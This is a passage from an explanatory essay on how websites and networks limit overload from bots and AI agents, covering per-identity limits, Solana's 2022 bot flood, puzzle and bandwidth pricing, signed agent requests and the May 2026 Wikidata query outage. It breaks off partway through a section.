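Kuzmanovic and Knightly also found that regular bursts can do this damage without any malicious intent. The same is true of requests to a website. Suppose 3,000 agents each check a page once a minute, on a server that can complete 100 requests a second. On average they use half its capacity. If they all send their requests at the start of the minute, the server needs 30 seconds to answer them, and if the agents give up after ten seconds, two thirds of the requests fail. The server is then idle for the rest of the minute, unless the agents retry. Adding jitter to the agents' schedules would solve the problem, but a limit of one request a minute per agent doesn't require it.

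### What limits per agent still do

Limits per identity remain useful because many overloads come from a few clients. If a faulty agent repeats a call 20 times a second, a limit of 60 requests an hour stops it after three seconds. The same limit stops a crude scraper running from one address. In both cases other users lose almost nothing, and the site doesn't have to work out whether the cause was malice or a mistake.

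Two GitHub incidents less than three weeks before the search outage had shown how much this separation matters. On April 9, a bug applied a rate limit to all users instead of only to the installation (one customer's copy of an app) that had exceeded it. A software update had also tripled or quadrupled the requests to an internal service, so the limit was reached sooner. In the two incidents that day, about 84% of requests to start a session with GitHub's coding agent were delayed, and the wait rose from less than a minute to as much as 54 minutes. GitHub fixed the problem partly by giving each installation its own credentials, so that one installation's excess would no longer block the others.

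Limits per identity also force a large scraper to spread its requests across many identities, but the requests often still share traits. All the requests from the 600,000 addresses carried what GitHub called "matching actor information". The company didn't specify what this was, but a site can use a shared trait of this kind to treat the traffic as one client. If it then applies a single limit to the whole group, *N* falls from 600,000 to one. To act before an outage, a site has to count requests by such traits continuously, because a count for each address would show nothing unusual.

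This method, known as clustering, works against operators who don't disguise their traffic well. An operator who knows that a site groups requests by how the client software describes itself can vary that description, and the site then has to find another trait. Each new trait also increases the risk of grouping unrelated people.

That risk is especially high with agents such as Meta's Muse, which acts for many people from the same cloud infrastructure. GitHub could block the 600,000 addresses because it judged them to be a single scraping operation. If the same number of Muse users had searched GitHub that afternoon, their requests might have resembled each other just as closely.

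## Solana's bot flood of April 2022 and charging for access

Limiting requests per identity does little when senders can create identities for free. A service can instead require money, a deposit, computing time or bandwidth for each request, so that using a thousand identities doesn't reduce the total a sender must provide. On April 30, 2022, bots sent six million requests a second to Solana, a public blockchain, at almost no charge, and it stopped working for seven hours. Solana moved toward such requirements afterward.

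### A race to buy tokens

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independently owned computers keep jointly. Solana calls these computers validators. They take turns as leader. The leader gathers incoming transactions into a block, and the others vote on whether to accept it.

That Saturday, a seller was issuing new NFTs (digital collectibles recorded on the blockchain) through a popular program called Candy Machine. The minimum price was fixed, and the first request to arrive got the NFT, so buyers ran bots that sent as many requests as they could. According to the Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022), traffic at individual machines passed 100 gigabits a second. The network normally processed about 2,700 transactions a second, according to CoinDesk's *Here’s Why Solana Ceased Block Production for 7 Hours on Saturday* (2022), so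 the bots sent over 2,000 times that number. The Foundation found no evidence of an attack.

Simple arithmetic shows why bots send so many requests when a failed one costs almost nothing. Suppose a token is worth $100 more than its price, and every attempt to buy it has the same chance of success. If there are *n* attempts in total, each wins $100/*n* on average, so it pays to add more until

*n* = value of the prize / cost of an attempt

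That happens at 10,000 attempts if each costs one cent, and at ten million if each costs a thousandth of a cent. The seller could also have removed the reason to race by holding a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until someone buys. Buyers willing to pay different prices then act at different moments, so being a millisecond faster rarely matters.

The flood stopped the network by disrupting validators' voting. Validators sometimes hold several competing versions of the latest blocks, called forks, and delete the others once one has enough votes. During the flood, too few votes got through. Forks piled up until validators ran out of memory and crashed, and even after rebooting, they had more forks than they could evaluate. Operators had to work out how far the network had got and restart it together from that point. Block production stopped at about 20:30 UTC and resumed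 at 03:30, and services for users took several more hours to return.

A similar outage in September 2021 had lasted 17 hours. The Foundation noted that the improved software kept working this time even as requests reached 100 times September's level. But the added capacity gave the bots no reason to send fewer requests.

### Connections, stake and fees

Until then, validators had accepted transactions in order of arrival, regardless of sender, over a protocol based on UDP. Like the UDP stream in Floyd and Fall's simulations, the bots could send at any rate, and the leader could not slow them down. The Solana Foundation announced three changes.

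Validators would switch to QUIC, a transport protocol from Google that has connections and flow control, so the receiver can limit each sender. Senders could still get around these limits by opening more connections, so the Foundation also planned to divide the leader's bandwidth by stake, the tokens that back a validator and give its votes their weight. A validator with 0.5% of the stake can send at least 0.5% of the packets, however much others send. If its owner splits it into 50 validators with 0.01% each, they still get 0.5% between them.

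The third change lets users pay to have their transactions executed sooner. The leader ranks transactions by

priority = additional fee / computing units requested

This matters mainly when many transactions need to change the same piece of data, such as the record of a token sale, because only one can change it at a time. If ten seconds' worth of changes compete for one second of processing time, those with the highest priority go first. A payment between two friends changes different data, so it can still enter the same block at a low fee. The Foundation called fees that work this way "neighborhood fees".

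A sender pays the fee only when the leader executes a transaction and includes it in a block. Most of the six million requests a second could never have reached that stage, so their senders would have paid nothing. The stake rule therefore has to limit requests as they arrive. The Foundation decided against using stake to rank transactions for execution, because people without stake may also submit them.

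Solana halted again later in 2022, but for other reasons. In June, a software bug stopped it for about four and a half hours (crypto.news, *Solana Network Resumes Block Production After Another Network Outage*). On September 30, a misconfigured machine apparently split the network, according to a validator operator quoted by Fortune (2022). As of spring 2026, the most recent outage listed by the monitoring service IsDown (*Degraded performance*, 2022) was from February 2024. This record is only weak evidence that the remedies worked, because validators also got software that used less memory, and a list of outages doesn't show how often users' transactions failed under bot load while the network kept running.

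### Puzzles as postage

The idea of requiring something other than money from senders is much older than Solana. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that anyone sending an email should first solve a small computational puzzle. They wanted to deter bulk senders without making a note to a friend as expensive as a postage stamp, and they suggested the same method for any shared resource.

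A suitable puzzle is moderately hard to solve and very easy to check, for example taking ten seconds of computing to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Solving many puzzles together must not reduce the computing time needed for each. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender can't reuse a solution. At ten seconds each, a person who sends 60 emails a day uses ten minutes of computing time, while a spammer can send at most 8,640 a day from one machine. Dwork and Naor also let recipients list correspondents who didn't need to solve puzzles, and some of their puzzles had a secret shortcut that an authority could use to send approved bulk mail for a fee.

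Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that the average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. They then considered a spammer who buys machines that each cost about $1 a day to run, and who wants to earn another $1 a day from each. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per email, and at that price 2,000 emails bring in $2. To keep each machine below 2,000 emails a day, each puzzle must take 43 seconds.

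Spammers can also hijack other people's machines. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them and set a target of cutting spam to 1% of legitimate email. To meet that target, each hijacked machine could send only 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes to solve.

| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
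| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Margin above the average sender | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers whose daily email exceeds the margin | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers who exceed the limit in some hour | 5% | 13% |

The margin in the first column allows for spammers' machines being four times as fast as other people's. The last two rows come from the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent very little email, but a few sent far more than the average, and many switched on their computers just before sending, which left no time to solve puzzles in advance. Laurie and Clayton concluded that puzzles hard enough to stop spam would also stop a good deal of ordinary email. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork came to agree that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable.

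*Portcullis* (Parno, Wendlandt and colleagues, 2007) objected that an arithmetic error undermined the analysis, and that puzzles were viable at the profits spammers then made. It cited the May 2004 version, but by that September Laurie and Clayton had corrected the error and kept their conclusion. The objection about profits still has some force against the first column. In the corrected paper, a 2.2-second puzzle is enough at the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, and the 43-second figure assumes that the price returns to its old peak. But the calculation for hijacked machines doesn't depend on spammers' profits.

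### A price that rises until the request gets through

Portcullis uses puzzles in a way that avoids much of this problem. It protects networks in which routers give priority to packets from senders that the recipient has permitted. An attacker can disable such a network by flooding it with requests for permission. An honest sender needs to get only one request through, so it can spend several seconds solving a puzzle for that request.

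The sender first solves an easy puzzle. If the request fails, it solves one that takes twice as long, and keeps doubling the difficulty until a request succeeds. A congested router forwards the requests with the hardest puzzles first and discards repeated solutions. Nobody has to know how strong the attack is or set the difficulty in advance.

Suppose an attacker has 20,000 computers, and a link can carry 10,000 requests a second. If the attacker keeps the link full, it can put an average of only two seconds' computing into each request. An honest sender who puts in four seconds gets through at least half the time, because the attacker can match that effort only half the time. The result depends on the attacker's total computing power, however it is divided among machines or identities. Parno and colleagues proved that the expected wait grows in proportion to the number of attacking computers,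 and that no method can do better if routers can't tell honest senders from attackers.

In a simulation of the Internet with these numbers, honest senders waited about eight seconds on average. The result against attackers who solved puzzles didn't change when only the victim's internet provider used Portcullis. But in that case, attackers who simply flooded the network could still shut out about 15% of honest senders, because their traffic congested routers further away that didn't check puzzles.

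The proof assumes that all computers are equally fast. Parno and colleagues found that a desktop computer was 38 times as fast as a mobile phone, so a puzzle that takes the computer four seconds would take the phone two and a half minutes. They suggested that phone companies could solve a limited number of puzzles for their customers.

### Asking honest clients to send more

A service can also ask clients for bandwidth in exchange for access. *DDoS Defense by Offense* (Walfish, Vutukuru and colleagues, 2006) describes speak-up, a system that responds to an attack by asking every client to send more traffic. They assumed that attackers already send about as much as they can, while honest clients leave most of their connection unused, so only the honest clients can send much more.

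Suppose a server completes 100 requests a second. Honest clients send it *g* = 50 a second, and attackers send *B* = 1,000. If the server drops the excess at random, honest clients get

share without speak-up = *g* / (*g* + *B*)

which is under 5% of the server, or about five requests a second. Now suppose the honest clients could send *G* = 1,000 requests a second if they used their whole connection. With speak-up they get

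share with speak-up = *G* / (*G* + *B*)

or half the server, which covers their entire demand.

In the version that Walfish and colleagues built, each waiting client uploads meaningless data to a machine in front of the server. Whenever the server is free, the client that has uploaded the most gets in. The amount of data needed to get in thus adjusts to the attack without anyone setting it. Clients don't have to be identified, which would be hard because an attacker can pretend to be many clients and many honest users may share one address. Each byte still has to come over somebody's connection. As Walfish and colleagues put it, "taxing clients is easier than identifying them". They proved that if the server takes requests at regular intervals, a client that supplies a given fraction of the uploaded data gets at least half that fraction of the service, however the others time their uploads.

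A test of speak-up used 25 honest clients and 25 attackers on equally fast connections. Each honest client made two requests a second, and each attacker tried to make 40 a second. A server with a capacity of 100 requests a second should in theory have met all the honest demand, but the test required a capacity of 115 because honest clients paused between uploads and the attackers didn't.

The extra traffic can slow down people who have nothing to do with the attack. When ten clients using speak-up shared a slow link with someone downloading small files from another site, those downloads took up to six times as long. Walfish and colleagues chose an unusually slow link for this test. They also conceded that clients with fast connections gain more than others, and that speak-up treats a crowd of honest users like an attack, so all of them have to send the extra traffic.

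Parno and colleagues criticised speak-up mainly for this inequality. An office connection could be over 1,500 times as fast as a dial-up modem, compared with a 38-fold difference in computing speed. In their simulation, a fifth of honest senders using speak-up needed half a minute or more to get through against 20,000 attackers. But speak-up's designers had intended it to protect servers rather than congested networks.

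Speak-up relies on honest clients having more unused bandwidth than attackers, which fits people at home better than agents. An agent in a data centre has a fast connection whether it is scraping a site or buying a ticket for someone, so speak-up favours it over a person on a phone.

### Anubis

In 2025, many open-source projects began putting a puzzle page called Anubis in front of their websites to hold off scrapers. Iaso, who wrote Anubis, explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that scrapers were overloading a server that held program code. Some clicked the same link several times in one second.

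The server sends a visitor's browser a piece of text. The browser combines it with a number, runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random, and tries new numbers until the output starts with enough zeros. Four zeros take about 65,000 tries on average, and each further zero takes 16 times as many. The server checks the answer with a single calculation and gives the browser a cookie that admits it for a week. Only clients that describe themselves as "Mozilla", as nearly all browsers do, get the puzzle, so a bot that doesn't claim to be a browser gets in without solving it.

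Anubis turned away a large share of scrapers at first. According to Slashdot, only about 3.2% of requests to the code server of GNOME, the Linux desktop project, got past it in March 2025. In November, Brucker's *More attacks by dump AI-bots* (2025) reported "quite some success" on his own server, but predicted that crawlers would learn to solve the puzzles once enough sites used them.

In August 2025, Codeberg, a site that hosts open-source code, announced that crawlers seemed to have learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. In *It seems like the AI crawlers learned how to solve the Anubis*, moelf shared the statement on the forum Hacker News. Ryabitsev-Prime, who looks after the servers for the Linux kernel's code, likewise wrote that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros. Those servers were receiving about 40,000 requests a minute, many for pages that take substantial computation to produce.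 Anubis and some analysis of the requests still removed about 45%, far less than GNOME's 97%, although the two sites may not have faced the same scrapers.

The puzzles take so little computation that the work of solving them can hardly explain Anubis's early success. In *Anubis*, a critique from August 2025, Ormandy tested the smallest machine that Google's cloud offers for free. It could make about two million tries a second, enough to solve the default puzzle in a thirtieth of a second. He estimated that it could gain a week's access to some 11,500 sites in six minutes. Anubis probably worked because many scrapers couldn't run JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and so never attempted the puzzle. Iaso also gives this explanation, and adds that Anubis deliberately admits any scraper that solves the puzzle, because by then it behaves like a browser. An agent that operates a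 real browser for its user passes automatically.

The weekly cookie reduces the computation further, because Anubis requires only one puzzle for a week of requests, whereas Dwork and Naor's scheme required a computation for every message. If each of the 600,000 addresses that overloaded GitHub's search had needed its own cookie, Ormandy's free machine could have solved all the puzzles in a little over five hours.

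Raising the difficulty would mostly hurt legitimate visitors. Corbet, an editor at the Linux news site LWN, pointed out that scrapers often run on other people's computers, so their operators have little reason to care about the extra work. The work is a burden for visitors with old phones, and those without JavaScript can't get in at all. SourceHut, another code host, tried Anubis and then chose a tool that doesn't need JavaScript, according to Andy (2025), in *Anubis for Debian Server?*. In *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the page that visitors see while they wait, Techaro describes the puzzle as a stopgap to buy time for better ways of recognising automated browsers.

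### Who can pay

When access is proportional to payment, a sender gains nothing by posing as several. A sender who poses as eleven, as in the fair router example, has to divide the same budget among all eleven identities, and together they get no more access than a single identity with the whole budget would. Separate senders don't gain access by coordinating either, because pooling their budgets doesn't increase the total.

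The methods differ in what they charge, and in whether the price rises when demand does:

| Method | What the sender pays with | Does the price rise with demand? | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solana's stake rule | Tokens held as stake | No price per request | Large holders |
| Solana's priority fee | Money | Yes | People willing and able to pay more |
| Portcullis | Computing time | Yes | Owners of many or fast computers |
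| Speak-up | Bandwidth | Yes | People with fast connections |
| Anubis | Computing time, once a week | No | Anyone with a modern browser |

A fixed fee or puzzle difficulty limits the total load only if it is set high enough. Under Anubis, fifty agents started by one principal can solve their fifty puzzles in less than two seconds in total, and can then send any number of requests. A fee that rises with demand keeps climbing until some senders give up or have to wait.

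Charging for access also works less well if an attacker can steal the means of payment. Someone who hijacks computers gets computing power and bandwidth that the owners have paid for. If the scraping of GitHub came from a botnet, as the company's technology chief first suspected, puzzles would have burdened the owners of the hijacked machines instead of the attacker. Money and stake are harder to steal from hijacked machines, which is an argument for charging money despite Dwork and Naor's worry about the cost of ordinary messages.

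But requiring users to spend money, computing time or bandwidth for access favours those who have more of it. Floyd and Allman made this objection to Briscoe's plan for charging by congestion, and it applies more strongly when agents compete with people. A company that runs a thousand agents on rented servers can outspend a person with an old phone in computing time, bandwidth and usually money. It could therefore get the last appointment at a clinic even if the person needs it more.

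## Signed requests and permission to send

Charging for access favours senders who have more to spend. A service that can recognise its senders can instead decide whom to admit and how much each may use. *Preventing Internet Denial-of-Service with Capabilities* (Anderson, Roscoe and Wetherall, 2003) proposed a version of this for computer networks, in which a computer needs "permission to send" before it can send data to another. *A DoS-limiting Network Architecture* (Yang, Wetherall and Anderson, 2005) developed the idea into a detailed design called TVA.

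### Permission for a set amount of data

In TVA, the receiver gives a sender a token, called a capability, that lets it send a set amount of data within a set time, such as 100 kilobytes in 10 seconds. The sender attaches the token to its packets, and routers forward those packets ahead of ordinary ones.

Routers have to check tokens without knowing the sender or consulting the receiver. The sender's first packet is a request for permission. Each router on the way stamps it with the time and a code computed from the sender's and receiver's addresses, the time and a secret number. The receiver combines each stamp with the amount of data and the time limit it grants, and returns the results as the token. When later packets arrive, each router repeats the calculation and compares the result with the token. Nobody can forge a token without the routers' secrets, and a token works only between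 the two addresses used to compute it.

A receiver that misjudges a sender does little harm, because each grant is small. A public server can give every newcomer a first allowance and refuse to renew it for those who misuse it. Yang and colleagues simulated this on a link of 10 megabits a second. The server allowed every sender, including 100 attackers, to send 32 kilobytes in 10 seconds. The attack delayed some file transfers by about two seconds and ended within five seconds. The attackers' allowances added up to 3.2 megabytes, which the link can carry in under three seconds.

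Attackers can also grant tokens to one another, which is how a Coremelt attack gets around permission schemes. TVA therefore divides a busy link equally among receivers. With one accomplice receiving the attackers' data, the average transfer time rose only from 0.31 to 0.33 seconds. But with a thousand accomplices behind the same link, an honest receiver's share would fall to about a thousandth of the link's capacity.

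### Flooding the request channel

A newcomer's first request can't carry a token, so it needs some other protection. TVA reserves 5% of each link for requests and caps them at that share. As Parno and colleagues recount, Argyraki and Cheriton objected that several thousand attackers could easily fill this small channel, so that honest newcomers would never get a token. On a one-gigabit-per-second link, 5% is 50 megabits a second, which 5,000 attackers can fill by sending 10 kilobits a second each. Argyraki and Cheriton added that any method good enough to protect the requests could protect all traffic, which would make tokens unnecessary.

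TVA defends against floods of requests by labelling each request with the connection through which it entered a network, and serving the labels in turn. A flood through one connection then mainly delays other requests that came through it. However, Yang and colleagues tested this only with attackers and honest users in separate queues, which assumes that the labels can separate them. When Parno and colleagues simulated the defence on a map of the whole Internet, the labels were too coarse to do so.

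Parno and colleagues had a better answer to the second objection. A sender needs only one request to get through, so if half of all requests are lost, two attempts are enough on average. A TCP connection, however, is useless if it loses half its packets. A rough defence can therefore be good enough for requests even if it is far too weak for other traffic. But if 99% of requests are lost, a sender needs a hundred attempts on average, so the request channel still needs some protection, and they chose puzzles to provide it.

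TVA required changes to routers and to the computers at both ends, and internet providers never adopted it widely. Yang and colleagues also considered having senders sign their requests cryptographically, but rejected this as too hard to introduce. Signing is easier to introduce on today's web, because websites can check signatures without any change to routers and a few companies send most of the agent traffic.

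### How an agent signs a request

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the private key, which the signer keeps secret, can produce a signature. The signer publishes the public key so that anyone can check the signature. The web standard HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) defines how a program can sign parts of a web request.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is adapting this method to bots and agents. In September 2026 the group published the first version of its draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), whose authors work at Cloudflare and Google. The draft replaced Meunier and Major's own August draft and expires in March 2027 unless the group renews it.

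Suppose a company runs agents under the name agents.example, and one of them wants to search for flights at travel.example. The company has published its public key in a key directory, a small file at a fixed place on its website. The search then goes as follows:

1. The agent writes a short text that contains the name travel.example, the address of the key directory, the current time, an expiry time five minutes later and the key's identification code. It signs the text and sends the signature and these details with its request.
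2. Travel.example fetches the key directory, unless it has saved a copy from an earlier visit.
3. It finds the key with the right code and checks that the signature fits the text, that the text names travel.example and that the expiry time hasn't passed.
4. It counts the request against the quota for agents.example, for instance 20 requests a second, and sends a 429 reply if the quota is used up.

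The site counts requests by the address of the key directory, so the quota stays the same when an agent moves to a different network address or its company replaces the key. A company that signs the requests of 600,000 machines under one directory gets one quota for all of them.

A valid signature proves only that the signer holds a key published at that address. As Meunier and Major note, it doesn't show who operates the agent. It also doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Someone who intercepts the request can reuse its signature for other pages on the same site until the signature expires, unless the agent signed the page's address too. A site that notices such reuse can reply with a 429 and ask for a new signature.

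Signatures also give attackers new ways to overload a site. Checking them takes computing time, and when a request gives a directory address the site hasn't seen before, the site has to fetch a file from a server the sender chose. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size of these files and the time they wait for them. They also require sites to keep their saved copy when a directory is unreachable. Otherwise, if one agent company's directory failed, sites across the web could be unable to recognise any of that company's agents.

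### How much each sender should get

A site that knows who is sending requests still has to decide how many to allow each sender. A quota of 20 requests a second gives each sender 72,000 an hour. If agents.example serves 100,000 people an hour, each person gets less than one request on average, while a hobbyist running one agent under his own name can use all 72,000. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agent companies publish their purpose and expected request rate. This would help sites plan, but they would still have to decide how many requests each company should fairly get.

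Per-sender quotas also don't cap the total number of requests, but a site could fix this by adding TVA's limited grants. After checking a signature, it could issue a pass for 50 searches within the next ten minutes. A server that completes 100 searches a second can complete 60,000 in ten minutes, so it would issue at most 1,200 passes and ask other agents to wait. Meunier and Major mention that a site can check one signature and then issue a credential for later requests, but they leave the details to others.

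One party could still collect most of the passes by using many names. A web domain typically costs about ten dollars a year, and its owner can create any number of subdomains, each with its own key directory. The draft lets companies publish keys at other addresses on a site, so even one subdomain can hold many identities. A travel site could give each domain a single quota, but unrelated customers of a hosting company may share its domain and would then have to share the quota. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one address and set up another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

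### Charging recognised agents

Charging for each request makes extra names less useful. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a service called pay per crawl. When a crawler requests a page without agreeing to pay, it receives the standard reply 402, "Payment Required", and a price. It can then repeat the request and accept the price. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site's owner. The crawler signs its requests, so Cloudflare knows whom to bill and other crawlers can't run up charges in its name.

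Other sites sell access by contract. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits only agents whose companies pay for its data licence, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Such a contract can include a request limit, but Yelp can enforce the limit only if it can recognise the customer's agents.

### Tying agents to their principals

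To give each principal a fair share, a site has to know which agents work for the same principal. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose *identity binding*, verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare this to licence plates, which link a car to its owner without displaying the owner's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and reveal it only to authorised parties, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

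They also propose giving each running copy of an agent an ID, which could show which agent started it. A site could then count requests from an agent's ten helpers toward that agent's quota. Existing login tokens can't link a helper to the agent that created it.

Web Bot Auth doesn't provide this link. Meunier and Major exclude authenticating human users, and advise against tying a key to a particular person, because sites could use it to track that person. Quotas per principal would therefore need a second credential. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers who obtained records of agent IDs could pick out valuable targets.

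In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (August 2026), an analysis written for and published by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues examine who could require such credentials. A company can control all its own agents, and a marketplace can require identification for entry. But in an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to everyone or make agents carry them. Reid and colleagues describe the existing identity systems for open environments as largely immature, and advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile.

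To prevent Sybil attacks, they suggest at most one basic credential per person, with every agent visibly tied to its principal. They concede that the usual ways of checking people, such as state documents, telephone numbers and credit cards, are hard to use on a large scale. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals, or one for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of fabricated identities. Some owners may simply run many agents, but in either case equal quotas per agent would give the average owner 88 times as much as someone with one agent.

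Payment systems already connect some agents to principals. With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, a cardholder authorises an agent to buy something, and the shop can see that an agent made the purchase. But the shop learns this only at checkout. The agent may have searched a hundred pages by then, and many agents search without buying anything.

### Traffic without signatures

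Most web requests, including those from people's browsers, have no signature. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature isn't evidence of anything, since the sender could be a person, a bot or an agent whose company hasn't adopted the protocol. A site can ask the sender to sign, but a person's browser can't.

TVA gave the lowest priority to traffic without tokens. On a website, the same rule could harm people more than scrapers. Suppose a server can complete 100 requests a second, and receives 60 from signed agents, 80 from people and 200 from scrapers that don't sign. It can either refuse requests at random or reserve 60 places a second for signed agents:

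| | Requests a second | Completed if the site refuses at random | Completed with 60 places reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agents | 60 | 18 | 60 |
| People | 80 | 24 | 11 |
| Unsigned scrapers | 200 | 59 | 29 |

The reservation protects all of the agents' requests, but people's chance of success falls from 29% to 14%. The site can also protect people who log in, but this leaves anyone without an account worse off.

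Chan and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels" with looser request limits than the pages for people, which would give agents a reason to use them. A site could close its agent channel in an emergency without shutting people out. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that time was short, because agents might soon use human interfaces well enough not to need a special channel; Muse already operates an ordinary browser.

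### The blocks of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several large companies blocked agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September. According to The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts. Users of Muse, xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the startup Instinct's agent reported failures on other sites that had previously worked, including Cars.com and Amtrak.

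These companies cited safety and site policies, not overload. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents moved money unsafely by using shared login details and reading information off the screen, according to *Обмеження та заборони* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. Amazon said that Muse's access violated its site policies. Amazon is also suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Perplexity argues that it acts with its users' permission. In August a US appeals court lifted an order that had restricted Perplexity, and the case continues.

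Some blocks are accidental. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) notes that sites may mistake agents for scrapers. Muse ran into bot checks at Walmart, even though Walmart is one of Meta's shopping partners and said it hadn't designed the checks to stop Muse. The evidence about Delta Air Lines is less clear. The Verge listed it among the companies that block agents, but according to InternetUA, Delta said only that it had no booking system for outside agents, and didn't confirm that it was blocking any on purpose.

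Other companies want agents as customers. Gap, Sephora and Best Buy also agreed to let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to agents.

### Who decides which agents get in

Signatures would help most in cases like Walmart's, where a site wants to admit an agent but can't distinguish it from a scraper. Without signatures, sites may add more tests for everyone. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects people to face more screens that ask them to prove they aren't robots. He also reports Meta's argument that sites lose customers when they turn away those customers' personal agents. Signing could also help small developers, because anyone with a domain can sign requests without first making an agreement with every website.

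But a site can also use a signature to exclude an agent. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Amazon relied on its conditions of use to block Muse because Muse had no name that Amazon could list in robots.txt, the file in which sites tell bots which pages to avoid. If Muse signed its requests, Amazon could refuse them automatically. Amazon has a commercial reason to exclude other companies' agents because it offers its own, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites.

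Small sites are unlikely to assess thousands of unknown domains themselves. They will probably rely on lists or default settings from a company like Cloudflare, which helped write the draft, filters traffic for a large share of websites and sells tools for charging agents. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's new default settings already block shopping agents. A new agent might then need approval from one or two companies before it could use much of the web, even though the protocol requires no approval.

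Sites blocked agents in 2026 without relying on signatures, so anonymity doesn't keep the web open to agents. Signatures alone wouldn't have changed the decisions of Amazon, Yelp or JPMorgan, which objected to the agents' terms of access or to the risks. Signing is therefore more likely to keep the web usable if it gets agents better access. If sites mostly use signatures to turn agents away, the companies that run agents will have good reason not to sign, and their requests will remain mixed with those of scrapers and people.

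## The Wikidata query outage of May 2026: a throttle that spread the failure

A rate limit can make an overload worse if it blocks a program that the service depends on. In May 2026, scrapers overloaded the database behind the Wikidata Query Service, and the database's throttle then blocked the program that keeps its data up to date. The data became stale, which caused wikidata.org, a separate website, to start limiting the bots that edit it.

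### Why one query can be expensive

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers edit and Wikipedia draws on. It belongs to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. Each fact is a "triple", such as "Paris, country, France". People can look up single items on wikidata.org. The query service answers questions that span many items, such as which museums in Italy hold paintings by women. The query service uses its own copy of the data, in a database program called Blazegraph. Another program, the updater, copies each edit from wikidata.org.

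According to Wikidata's *SPARQL query service/WDQS graph split*, the copy held over 16 billion triples before Wikimedia split it up, and rebuilding it took a month or two.

A short query can cause a lot of work. On Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where Wikimedia's engineers and users discuss faults, a newcomer complained that a simple query kept failing. The query was meant to list every item in India, the region each one belongs to, and the names of both, which came to almost 200,000 results. The first 1,000 took about four seconds, so the full list would take 13 minutes at that pace. The service stops any query after one minute, according to slides by Malyshev (2018).

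The service therefore limits processing time as well as failed requests. According to a reply to theQman in *how to handle too many requests on wikidata using sparqlwrapper*, the official limits for each client are 60 seconds of processing and 30 failing queries per minute. Limiting processing time is fairer than counting all requests alike, for the same reason that Sheng and colleagues counted tokens on model servers. But like other limits per identity, these don't cap the total. The service identifies a client by its network address and the software name it sends, so a scraper that changes either one gets a new allowance.

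### From Thursday to Monday

The outage began at 15:10 UTC on Thursday, May 7, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which draws on Wikimedia's incident report. Wikimedia's engineers recorded their work in the Phabricator task *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). By 17:00, all the query servers at Wikimedia's data centre in Virginia were too far behind on updates, while those in Texas were unaffected. After the engineers limited a group of scrapers, fewer queries timed out, but the Virginia servers kept falling further behind even though the worst of the load that started the problem had passed.

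The throttle was the reason, because it treated the updater like any other client and answered its changes with 429 replies once the database was overloaded. The updater probably wasn't sending more work than before. For example, if its changes normally take 30 seconds of processing per minute and the overload makes everything take three times as long, the same changes take 90 seconds, which is over the limit of 60.

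The problem then spread to wikidata.org through a protection called maxlag. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error* (2026), an engineer explains that wikidata.org starts holding back bots when the query service has been more than ten minutes behind for some time. The rule affects only bots that follow Wikidata's request to check for lag, so people can still edit by hand.

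On Friday the engineers took the main query servers in Virginia out of public use at 09:45 and put them back at 10:51. According to several undated comments on maxlag that seem to describe the same morning, the lag reached 51 minutes, returned to normal at about 10:00 and started growing again soon after 11:00. The engineers then imposed much stricter limits on the most aggressive clients, but the outage continued through the weekend.

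On Monday, May 11, the engineers found a scraper they had missed. After they added a rule against it, timeouts fell to their usual level, and the outage ended at 13:50 after almost 95 hours. At the worst point, half of all outside queries had timed out, and six servers had answered from data more than 20 hours old, Novaknown reports. Even successful queries might have returned facts that an editor had corrected the day before. The engineers later lifted Friday's limits, which had also caught legitimate users.

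### Which repair cuts which link

The failure spread in four steps:

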